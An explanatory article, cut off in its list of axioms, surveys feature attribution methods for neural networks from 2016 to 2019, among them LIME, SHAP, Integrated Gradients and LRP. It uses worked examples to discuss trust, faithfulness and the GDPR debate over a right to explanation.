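# Feature attribution as a route to trust in neural networks: the methods of 2016 to 2019 and their critics

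## Why explanations were expected to earn trust

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine learning model by assigning each feature of the input (each word, pixel or measurement) a number for how much it contributed. Between 2016 and 2019 researchers published several of the best-known attribution methods. Many of them justified the work by pointing out that neural networks were moving into medicine, lending and the courts, and that nobody could follow the networks' computations in any useful sense. They argued that if people could see which features drove a prediction, they could decide whether to trust it.

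### A network, a prediction and a list of scores

A neural network can be treated as a function f that takes a list of numbers, the input features x, and returns a score f(x), often the probability that the input belongs to some class. Training sets the network's internal numbers, its weights, so that the scores fit a large set of labelled examples. Anyone with the network can read its weights, but reading them does little to explain its decisions. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018) contrasts this with a decision tree, where a person can find the reason for a decision by following the steps that led to it. A deep network may have millions of weights, and nobody can predict how they will act together, which is why people call such networks black boxes.

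*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced the attribution method LIME, gives a medical example of an attribution. A model predicts that a patient has the flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as counting towards flu and the absence of fatigue as counting against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model predicts a flu probability of 0.80 for this patient and 0.30 for a record with none of the three notes in it. That empty record is the baseline, the reference input that stands for "feature absent". An attribution might then assign +0.35 to sneezing, +0.25 to headache and −0.10 to no fatigue, which add up to the 0.50 difference between baseline and prediction. For an image, the scores belong to pixels or regions, and a heatmap of them over the picture is called a saliency map.

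If the model were linear, anyone could work out these scores by hand by multiplying each feature's weight by the difference between its value and the baseline. This does not work for a neural network, whose output might rise only when sneezing and headache occur together. The model does not determine how to divide the credit between the two symptoms, and different attribution methods divide it differently.

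Attributions for neural networks are post-hoc explanations, computed after training for a model that was not designed to be readable. The alternative, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin later urged for high-stakes decisions, is an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its computation. Whether a person can follow a model depends on its size as much as its type. Lipton (2016) pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a deep decision tree or a linear model with very many inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

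### Why a good test score seemed insufficient

Developers usually check a model on a test set, labelled examples that they set aside before training. The test score measures how often the model is right on data like the training data. If the whole dataset has a flaw, the training and test sets share it, and developers cannot detect it from the score.

One such fault is leakage, where the data contain a signal that will be missing in real use. Ribeiro and colleagues cited a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the target outcome. A model can use the number to do very well on the test set and then fail on new patients. People would be unlikely to notice this from the predictions and the raw records, but they would easily spot "patient ID" near the top of a list of feature scores.

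Leakage is a special case of a wider problem, the spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not in use. Snow is a spurious feature if the wolves in a set of photographs happen to stand in it. Ribeiro and colleagues found others in a classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier got 94% of the held-out posts right, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high scores to the header words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Even with the headers removed, the classifier relied on the names of people who posted a lot, which would not carry over to other posts either.

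A model can also be dangerous when its data are accurate. Lipton retold an example from Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015), whose model of pneumonia patients assigned a lower risk of death to those who also had asthma. Asthmatic patients in the hospital records did die less often, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who gets treated first, those patients would lose the care that had made the prediction correct. Testing the model on other patients from the same records would not reveal the problem, because the association would hold for them too.

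Lipton argued that people generally ask for interpretability when what a model optimises, usually predictive accuracy on a test set, differs from what matters in deployment. For example, an employer wants hiring decisions to be productive, ethical and legal, but can't easily express ethics and legality as a number to maximise.

An attribution would help a great deal in the newsgroup case, but mostly because the reader already knows that "Posting" is irrelevant to atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues openly expected people to use their prior knowledge of the subject to accept or reject a prediction. The asthma case is harder. A doctor who sees asthma lowering the risk score will probably be puzzled, but the score contains no information about treatment, so the doctor has to supply that part of the explanation. A reader with no expectations about the subject has very little to judge by.

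### What "trust" was supposed to mean

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished trust in a prediction, which is a user's willingness to act on it, from trust in a model, which is the expectation that it will behave reasonably in use. They proposed explaining individual predictions to address the first, and showing users a small set of explained predictions, chosen to represent the model's behaviour, to address the second.

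The paper aims both to get models used and to help people catch bad ones, and these aims can conflict. It starts from the concern that people will not use a model they distrust, and cites evidence that explanations make people more willing to accept movie recommendations. But in its best example, the explanation gives people a reason to reject a model that looked good. An explanation that made people trust every model more would increase use but make them less likely to catch the bad ones.

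Research on automation already had a better target, calibrated trust, which is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) traces the idea to work by Lee and See from 2004. Too much trust leads people to follow a model's output when it is wrong (overreliance), and too little leads them to ignore a model that would have helped them.

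Lipton objected in the same year that LIME appeared, and he named the LIME paper among his examples. He wrote that researchers kept offering interpretability as a condition for trust, and asked, "But what is trust?" If trust is confidence that the model will perform well, he argued, then a sufficiently accurate model has earned it and the explanation serves no purpose. If it is a feeling of ease with a model one understands, the feeling may have no obvious use. Trust could also mean confidence that the model will do well on the real objective where that differs from the training objective. For instance, one might trust a crime forecast to be accurate but not to account for racial bias in the data or for its own effect on which neighbourhoods the police patrol. Or trust might mean being comfortable with handing over control, in which case it matters which examples the model gets right as well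 as how many, because relying on a model does no additional harm if it errs only where people also err.

The objection is a good one, and it applies to experiments as well as definitions. A researcher who asks people to rate their trust from one to seven could be measuring any of these kinds of trust. Explanations can contribute much only to confidence about the real objective and comfort with handing over control, and researchers could study comfort with handing over control without any explanations, by comparing the model's mistakes with people's.

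*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) gave the fullest reply, starting from how sociologists describe trust between people. It says that a person trusts a model if they believe it can keep to some contract and accept vulnerability to what it does. The contract is whatever the person is counting on, such as correct answers or equal treatment of two groups. It has to be explicit because the same model can deserve trust for one contract and not for another. Trust also requires risk, such as the chance that a borrower will default after a loan officer relies on an automated credit score.

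Jacovi and colleagues then separated trust from trustworthiness, which is the model's actual ability to keep the contract. Trust is warranted if trustworthiness causes it. Their test is to make the model worse and see whether people's trust falls. Suppose a user trusts a medical tool because its interface looks expensive. The tool may well be good, since a large budget pays for both the interface and the model, but the user's trust is unwarranted because it would stay the same if the predictions got worse. Jacovi and colleagues treat "calibrated" as another word for warranted, but this user's trust might match the tool's quality by luck, which would make it calibrated without being warranted.

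The reply settles part of Lipton's question. It doesn't count merely feeling at ease with a model as trust, and it shows what an explanation could add beyond accuracy. A model that is right half the time on a two-way choice does no better than chance overall. But if an explanation shows that the model does well on one recognisable group of cases and badly on the rest, the user can anticipate when to believe it, although its accuracy has not changed. On this account, an explanation also succeeds if it lowers trust in a model that cannot fulfil its contract.

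On this account, asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task with nothing at stake measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. Jacovi and colleagues looked at ERASER, an interpretability benchmark of seven text datasets, and judged that only two or three of its tasks took enough effort and carried enough risk for the question of trust to be meaningful.

### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

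The idea that people can judge a model by its explanation has a further weakness, because people see only the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, asked researchers to distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, from plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person. They worried about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a sensible-looking explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. That may be worse than no explanation, since the judge will believe the stated reasons were the real ones.

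People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg show why with an imaginary system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. None of the highlights accurately describes what the model did, but users find the words more convincing than the punctuation, so they follow the model more often when it is right and their performance improves.

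Jacovi and Goldberg wanted researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is rather than reject every explanation with a flaw. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong about some inputs, and they thought researchers would probably never find a perfectly faithful one. By measuring the degree of faithfulness, researchers could establish that a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

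### Demand from governments

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, also wanted explanations. In 2016 it announced its Explainable AI programme to fund systems that users could understand and trust appropriately, a stated aim closer to calibrating trust than to increasing it.

In Europe, the demand for explanations came from data protection law. The EU approved its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, to apply from May 2018. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) told machine learning researchers that the law would in effect let people demand an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. They pointed to the law's requirement to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", and to fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of global revenue, whichever is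 greater. They thought any adequate explanation would at least relate the input features to the prediction and say which features played the largest role, which is close to what feature attribution methods are meant to do.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, disagreed that the law grants a right to explanation. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears in Recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble. An earlier draft contained such a right, and the legislators appear to have left it out deliberately. On their reading, the law gives people a limited "right to be informed" about how a system works in general, but not about the reasons for a specific decision, such as the weight of each feature in one person's credit score. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the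 Right to Explanation*, took a position in between, arguing that the right is not illusory even though no single provision bears that name.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the GDPR gives people subject to automated decisions "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result, and that a complex formula does not satisfy this right. The Court suggested that for a credit profile, it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which a list of feature scores does not quite do.

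### The argument in four claims

Neither the law nor the funding shows that attributions do what their inventors hoped. For that, four things have to be true.

1. **The attribution reflects the model.** The features with high scores are the ones that the network's output really depends on. This is faithfulness, and a convincing heatmap is no evidence of it.
2. **The attribution is stable.** It changes little when the input, the random seed or the sampling changes slightly. If two nearly identical patients get the same prediction and very different explanations, it is hard to believe both explanations. Stability alone proves little, since a method could return the same wrong scores every time.
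3. **People read it correctly.** They understand what +0.35 for sneezing does and does not mean, and they know enough about the subject to notice when a score is strange.
4. **Their trust then moves towards the model's real reliability.** It rises where the model is right and falls where the model is wrong. A general rise in trust would not be enough, and neither would a result like that of the invented punctuation system, where people's reliance improves although the explanation is false.

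## Explaining a prediction by switching features off: LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known attribution methods, test what a prediction depends on by removing parts of the input and recording how the output changes. They need only the model's outputs, so they can explain a neural network, a forest of decision trees or any other model that returns a number. They differ in how they turn the recorded outputs into one score per feature.

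A text of two words is enough to show the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier like the one for newsgroup posts gives these scores for the atheism class:

| Words left in the text | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.25 |
| "Posting" | 0.45 |
| "God" | 0.30 |
| both | 0.90 |

On its own, "Posting" raises the score by 0.20 and "God" raises it by 0.05. Together they raise it by 0.65, which is 0.40 more than the sum of their separate effects. Which word gets credit for the extra 0.40 depends on the method, as with sneezing and headache in the flu example.

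### LIME, step by step

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates the model near one input with a much simpler model, which serves as the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues do this in five steps.

1. Divide the input into parts that can be on or off. In a text these are the distinct words. In an image they are superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Make variants of the input by switching off random parts, which means deleting words or greying out patches.
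3. Run the model on every variant and record its output.
4. Give each variant a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few nonzero coefficients to the weighted results. The coefficients are the attribution.

The parts can differ from what the network computes with. A text network usually works on embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent words, and a score for the 57th number in such a list would mean nothing to most people.

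In symbols, LIME's explanation of the input x is

ξ(x) = argmin [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ], over all g in G

Here f is the model, g is a candidate explanation, and G is the set of candidates, in this case linear models. "Argmin" means the g that makes the bracket smallest. L measures how badly g matches f near x, and Ω(g) measures how complicated g is. For L, Ribeiro and colleagues used a weighted squared loss:

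L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the sampled variants. For each variant, z is the text or image that goes into the model, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts are on. The model's output is f(z), and the linear model's estimate of it is g(z′), the sum of the coefficients of the parts that are on. The weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the variant and the original x, and the width σ controls how fast the weight falls with distance.

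Ω is zero if at most K parts have a nonzero coefficient and infinite otherwise, which limits an explanation to K parts. Finding the best K parts would take too long, so LIME first selects K parts with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refits their coefficients by least squares. With 5,000 variants, a laptop took under three seconds to explain one prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

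Inception mistook an acoustic guitar in one photograph for an electric guitar, a label it gave a probability of 0.32. Based on the patches LIME highlighted, Ribeiro and colleagues attributed the mistake to the fretboard, which is plausible because both kinds of guitar have one.

### How the choice of weights changes the scores

The definition of "close" affects the result considerably. If the four versions of the two-word text are each used once with equal weight, the best linear fit gives "Posting" a coefficient of 0.40, which is the average score with the word (0.675) minus the average without it (0.275). The same calculation gives "God" 0.25. Leaving out the version with both words off raises the coefficients to 0.60 and 0.45.

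LIME's default weights nearly ignore the empty text. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) found that, under the default settings of LIME's text package, a variant's weight depends only on the share of distinct words that are missing. For a two-word text, the weights are 1 for the full text, 0.50 for a text with one word left and 0.0003 for the empty text. Fitting the four texts with these weights again gives scores of 0.60 and 0.45, to two decimals. In real use, random sampling also affects how often each variant appears, which acts as a second set of weights and could change the scores again.

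The scores of 0.60 and 0.45 measure how far the output falls when each word is deleted from the full text. Deleting "Posting" lowers it from 0.90 to 0.30, and deleting "God" lowers it to 0.45. Both scores include the entire extra 0.40, because deleting either word loses all of it. The scores therefore add up to 1.05, well above the 0.65 that the two words contribute together, so they can't be read as shares of the prediction.

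Mardaoui and Garreau knew of no principled way to choose the width. In one document, the word "came" counted against the prediction at a width of about 0.1 and for it above 0.2. The default width is 0.25. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) found a similar problem in data tables, where LIME's parts are ranges of values such as "between 1.5 and 7.8". It showed that at certain widths a feature's coefficient can cancel out to zero.

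### SP-LIME: choosing which explanations to show

Ribeiro and colleagues used an algorithm called SP-LIME (short for "submodular pick") to choose a few explained predictions that represent the whole model. If a person has time to read B explanations, those explanations should cover the most important features and repeat each other as little as possible.

The algorithm first runs LIME on every available input. It puts the results in a table W with a row for each input i and a column for each word j, where Wᵢⱼ is the absolute value of the word's score. The overall importance of a word is Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ), so words that matter in many explanations rank highest. The coverage of a set of explanations is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of them, counting each word once.

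Finding the set of B explanations with the highest coverage is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast way to do it for large collections. SP-LIME therefore builds the set greedily, adding whichever explanation raises the coverage most at each step. Suppose "Posting", "God" and "Host" have importances of 3, 2 and 1.5. An explanation with "Posting" and "God" covers 5, so the algorithm picks it first. One with "Posting" and "Host" then adds 1.5, while one with only "God" adds nothing. Because an explanation adds less coverage when the set already includes some of its words, the greedy method is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

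This guarantee concerns how well the selected explanations cover LIME's scores, and does not ensure that they reveal the model's faults. A spurious feature that affects only a few inputs has low importance, so the algorithm may never select an explanation that contains it. Ribeiro and colleagues also left applying the algorithm to images for future work. A word's scores can be added up across documents, but there is no obvious way to do this for patches of photographs, because a patch of one photograph has no counterpart in the next.

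### SHAP: averaging over every order

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, pointed out that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same form, a starting value φ₀ plus a score φᵢ for each part that is on. They argued that the best way to set the scores is a rule from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's joint earnings among its members. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) treats the features as the members and the prediction as the earnings. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko had already explained predictions this way, so the main new contributions were the common framework and faster ways to compute the scores.

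The Shapley value of a feature is the amount it adds to the output, averaged over every order of switching the features on. The two-word text has two orders. If "Posting" comes first, it adds 0.20 and "God" then adds 0.45. If "God" comes first, it adds 0.05 and "Posting" then adds 0.60. The averages are 0.40 for "Posting" and 0.25 for "God", which add up to the total of 0.65. Together the words add 0.40 more than the sum of what each adds alone, and Shapley's rule splits this extra amount equally between them.

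For M features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in the set. v(S) is the model's output with only the features in S switched on, so the second bracket is how much feature i adds to that output. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two words, there are two possible sets, and the fraction for each is one half.

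For a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to the hand calculation with weights, φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), where the baseline E[xᵢ] is the feature's average.

### Is SHAP the only acceptable method?

Lundberg and Lee claimed that Shapley values are the only scores of this form with three desirable properties:

- Local accuracy: the starting value and the scores add up to the model's prediction.
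- Missingness: a part that is already absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, its score does not fall.

This claim is false as stated, though it would be a strong argument for SHAP if it were true. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample that uses the same order of the features every time. If "Posting" always comes first, it scores 0.20 and "God" scores 0.45. The scores still add up to 0.65, and the fixed order also has the other two properties, but "God" gets all of the extra 0.40 only because it comes second.

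The fixed order lacks symmetry, the property that two features get equal scores if they add the same amount to every set of other features. Lundberg and Lee thought that consistency implied symmetry. van Batenburg's bachelor's thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), refuted this with a model that returns 0 with both features off, 1 with either one on and 3 with both on. The features are interchangeable, so Shapley's rule gives each 1.5, but a fixed order gives one 2 and the other 1. van Batenburg also found that the formula printed in the 2017 theorem has the wrong weights, and proved a corrected theorem that includes symmetry. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) and Sarpong and Commey's survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), still state the theorem without symmetry.

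The error matters little for SHAP, since Shapley values are symmetric and hardly anyone would want scores that depend on an arbitrary order. But even the corrected theorem assumes that v(S) has already been defined, and there are several reasonable ways to define it.

### Kernel SHAP: Shapley values from a regression

Computing Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every combination of features. With 20 features there are already more than a million combinations, and Sarpong and Commey consider the exact calculation generally infeasible beyond that. Lundberg and Lee's solution, Kernel SHAP, relies on the fact that Shapley values also solve a weighted regression like LIME's. It has no complexity penalty, and a variant with k of its M parts on gets the weight

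π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts out of M. The weight is infinite for the full input and the empty one, which forces the fit to match the model exactly on both. With ten parts, a variant with one or nine parts on has a weight of 0.1, and a variant with five has a weight of about 0.0014. LIME's weights fall steadily as more parts go off, while Kernel SHAP's are high at both ends.

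In the two-word text, the infinite weights fix φ₀ at 0.25 and make the two scores add up to 0.65. The texts with one word left would, on their own, give scores of 0.20 and 0.05, whose sum is 0.40 too low. Because these texts have equal weights, splitting the shortfall equally gives the smallest squared error, so the scores are again 0.40 and 0.25.

The fit with equal weights gave the same two scores, but it estimates 0.80 for the full text instead of the model's actual output of 0.90, so it lacks local accuracy. With more than two features, the scores can also differ. If a model returns 1 when three features are all on and 0 otherwise, Shapley's rule gives each feature 1/3, while a regression with equal weights gives each 1/4.

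In practice, Kernel SHAP samples only some of the combinations. Lundberg and Lee tested it on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used only three of a hundred. With the same number of model runs, Kernel SHAP estimated the Shapley values more accurately than the older sampling method did. LIME's scores sometimes differed greatly from the Shapley values.

Lundberg and Lee proposed a faster approximation for neural networks, Deep SHAP, which computes Shapley values for small components of the network and combines them layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi objected that its scores depend on how the network arranges the calculation. Suppose a network multiplies three inputs, all equal to 1, and the baseline for each is 0. If it multiplies the first two and then multiplies the result by the third, Deep SHAP gives the three inputs scores of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If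 it starts with the last two, the first input gets 1/2 and the others get 1/4 each. Both networks compute the same function, and the actual Shapley values are 1/3 each.

### What "absent" means

Few models can run with a missing input, so a feature that is switched off must be replaced with something. Sarpong and Commey list three common choices. If a loan model's income feature is off, one can use a fixed baseline income, average the model's outputs over many other people's incomes, or average only over the incomes of people who match the applicant on the features that are still on. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by this last, conditional average, but to make it easier to compute they allowed the assumption that features are independent, which turns it into the average over everyone.

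When features are correlated, the conditional average can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi imagined a model that returns y² and ignores a second feature x. In nearly all the data x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, but in one rare case both are 5. Knowing that x is 5 is therefore enough to know that y is 5 and the output is 25. The average output is about 2.5, and the conditional version of SHAP splits the difference equally, giving each feature 11.25. Such a score could easily mislead an auditor checking that a model ignores a sensitive feature. In a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, the conditional version also gave nonzero scores to the other seven, while a version with a fixed baseline gave them zero.

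With a fixed baseline, though, the scores depend on the choice of baseline. If the baseline for a loan applicant is someone of the same age, age automatically gets a score of zero. Sundararajan and Najmi saw this as useful, because a rejected applicant can finish a diploma but cannot change their age. Someone checking the model for age discrimination would need a different baseline. Images have the same problem. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) used black to stand for "off" and applied LIME to a function that gave heavy weight to a patch that was already black. Switching that patch off changed nothing, so its score was zero, and it would look irrelevant on a saliency map.

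Replacing features without regard to the others also creates unnatural inputs, such as a record that combines a toddler's age with a surgeon's income, a text with half its words missing, or a photograph with grey patches. A network trained on whole texts and photographs may respond to these inputs in ways that reveal little about its behaviour in normal use. The conditional average keeps to realistic combinations, but it can give credit to features the network doesn't use. When features are correlated, users have to choose between these problems.

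### What on/off parts cannot express

LIME cannot explain some model behaviour, however it weights the variants. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no set of patches can represent it. In text, LIME deletes every copy of a word at once, so if "good" appears ten times, the explanation cannot show that only one of them mattered. It also cannot represent word order.

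A linear explanation also describes a model poorly when the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested measuring how well the linear model fits the sampled variants and showing this to the user. This would help, but a good fit can be misleading. In the two-word text, the linear model fitted without the empty text matches the other three variants perfectly. But it gives the empty text a score of −0.15, which is impossible for a probability, and neither coefficient shows that most of the effect comes from the two words together.

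### LIME's own test of faithfulness

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose workings they could read. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to tell positive reviews of books and DVDs from negative ones, and limited each model to at most ten words per review, so they knew which words it had used. They then had LIME choose up to ten words for every review in the test set and measured recall, the share of the words used by the model that LIME found.

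LIME's recall was above 90% for both kinds of model on both sets of reviews. A method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing one word often leaves a tree's output unchanged. This is good evidence for switching off several words at once, as LIME does.

Recall measures only whether the right words are on the list, not their scores. In the two-word text, scores of 0.40 and 0.25 would give full recall, and so would 0.60 and 0.45, or the same numbers with minus signs. The test also suits LIME because these models work directly on the presence of words, which is what LIME switches on and off. A deep network can respond to word order, context and combinations of many words.

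The later mathematical guarantees were also for simple models. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved in *Explaining the Explainer* that for a linear function LIME's scores are proportional to the function's true slopes, although poor settings can make LIME miss important features. Mardaoui and Garreau showed that LIME gives meaningful explanations of simple decision trees and linear models of text. Researchers cannot simply repeat the recall test on a deep network, because nobody knows which features the network really used.

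## Explaining a prediction from gradients: saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM

LIME and Kernel SHAP run the model many times to explain one prediction. Anyone who has the network can get an attribution much faster from its gradients, which are the slopes of the output with respect to each input number. Deep learning software already computes gradients to train networks, so the earliest gradient-based method needs only one extra pass through the network.

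### The slope of a class score

An image classifier computes a score for each class, such as "dog", from the pixel values. The gradient for one pixel is the rate at which the dog score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter and all the others stayed the same. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training to calculate how to adjust the weights, works backwards from the output through the layers. With the weights held fixed, it also gives the gradient for every pixel at once.

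Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used these gradients to draw saliency maps. They reasoned that close to a given image I₀, the class score S behaves roughly like a linear model:

S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The size of each entry in w then indicates how much the matching pixel matters. A colour pixel has three gradients, for red, green and blue, and the map shows the largest absolute value of the three. Bright spots are therefore the pixels where a small change would move the score most, in either direction.

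Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object, and they used the maps to locate objects with a network trained only on image labels. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, whose training was not limited to labels. That is a respectable result for a network trained without object locations, and it suggests that the gradients carry information about the object.

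However, a feature with a steep gradient can contribute little or nothing to the output. In the linear model f = 10a + b, with the input a = 0, b = 5 and a baseline of zero for both, the gradients are 10 and 1, but the whole output of 5 comes from b. For linear models, multiplying each gradient by the feature's value gives the same answer as the hand calculation. Researchers call this product "gradient × input", and it was a natural method to try next on networks.

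### Saturation

A network's slope can change between the baseline and the input, and then the slope at the input may be a poor guide to what happened along the way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, showed this with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU (rectified linear unit), the most common nonlinear step in neural networks, leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. Consider a network with a single input feature x and output f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x rises from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, and beyond that it stays at 1. Moving from a baseline of x = 0 to an input of x = 2 therefore changes the output from 0 to 1, and x must be responsible because there is no other feature. But the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so a saliency map and gradient × input would both give x a score of zero.

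The gradient correctly shows that a tiny change to x at that point has no effect, but a reader of an attribution usually wants to know what produced the prediction. This flattening, called saturation, is likely to be common where the output is a probability. If a logistic function turns a raw score into a probability p, the slope of p with respect to the score is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so gradients of the probability shrink when the network is most confident. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw class score, which avoids the flattening caused by the logistic function but not the flat regions inside the network. Sundararajan and colleagues found that the gradients for a picture of a fireboat focused on irrelevant features.

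### Integrated Gradients

Their solution, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along the whole way from the baseline to the input. For an image with a black baseline, this means computing gradients for a series of copies of the picture that start out black and brighten evenly until they reach the original. The score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

F is the network's output, x is the input and x′ is the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along this line, and the formula multiplies that average by the feature's change from baseline to input.

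In the one-input example, the point on the line is 2α. The slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the feature's change of 2 gives 1, which equals the rise in the output.

Software approximates the integral by computing the gradient at evenly spaced points. With five steps, at x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, two of the five slopes are 1 and the estimate is 0.8. With 25 steps it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the true value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Users can check the result, because the scores should add up to the difference between the network's outputs at the input and at the baseline. If they don't, the approximation needs more steps.

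Sundararajan and colleagues tried the method on five kinds of network. A network that classified questions by the type of answer they required used the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, which looks like a spurious feature. In a chemistry network, several atoms in the same molecule got identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. The researchers then found that the network's design did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms. This is strong evidence that attributions can help with debugging, because anyone can check the design for the fault. Their medical example, in which the scores for a retinal scan fell on a few spots that looked like lesions, is weaker because a plausible map of one scan is little evidence that the map is faithful.

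### Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and hands it back one layer at a time, giving each unit a share in proportion to what it contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to unit j in the next layer. If unit j holds a relevance of 0.6 and two units contributed 2 and 1 to it, they get 0.4 and 0.2. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) explains that a common version adds a small constant to keep the denominator away from zero. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) notes that the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what that constant and the network's biases (fixed numbers that units add to their inputs) absorb. In the saturation example, the ReLU is off at x = 2 and the whole output comes from the bias of 1, so the bias absorbs all the relevance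 and x gets none. Sundararajan and colleagues counted LRP among the methods that deal with saturation, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that this version is equivalent to gradient × input up to a scaling factor, ignoring the small constant.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input back through the network instead of gradients. When x goes from 0 to 2, the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0 and the final output rises by 1, so DeepLIFT gives x the full score of 1. It does this in a single backward pass, so it needs much less computation than Integrated Gradients.

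### Axioms in place of tests

Sundararajan and colleagues first looked for a way to test attributions by experiment. One option, from *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), is to scramble the pixels with the highest scores and see how far the class score drops. But a scrambled photograph is unlike anything in the training data, and the score might drop for that reason alone. Another option is to check whether the high scores fall inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf. Comparing the scores with the box can't establish whether the attribution is wrong or the network uses the leaf to recognise the butterfly.

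In every test they could think of, a bad result might come from the altered data, from the network or from the attribution method. They therefore wrote down properties that any good method should have, called axioms, and looked for a method that had them:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature's score is not zero. A second part, also called the dummy axiom, requires a score of zero for any feature that the output never depends on.
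- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however they compute it.
- Completeness: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). This is what Lundberg and Lee called local accuracy.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

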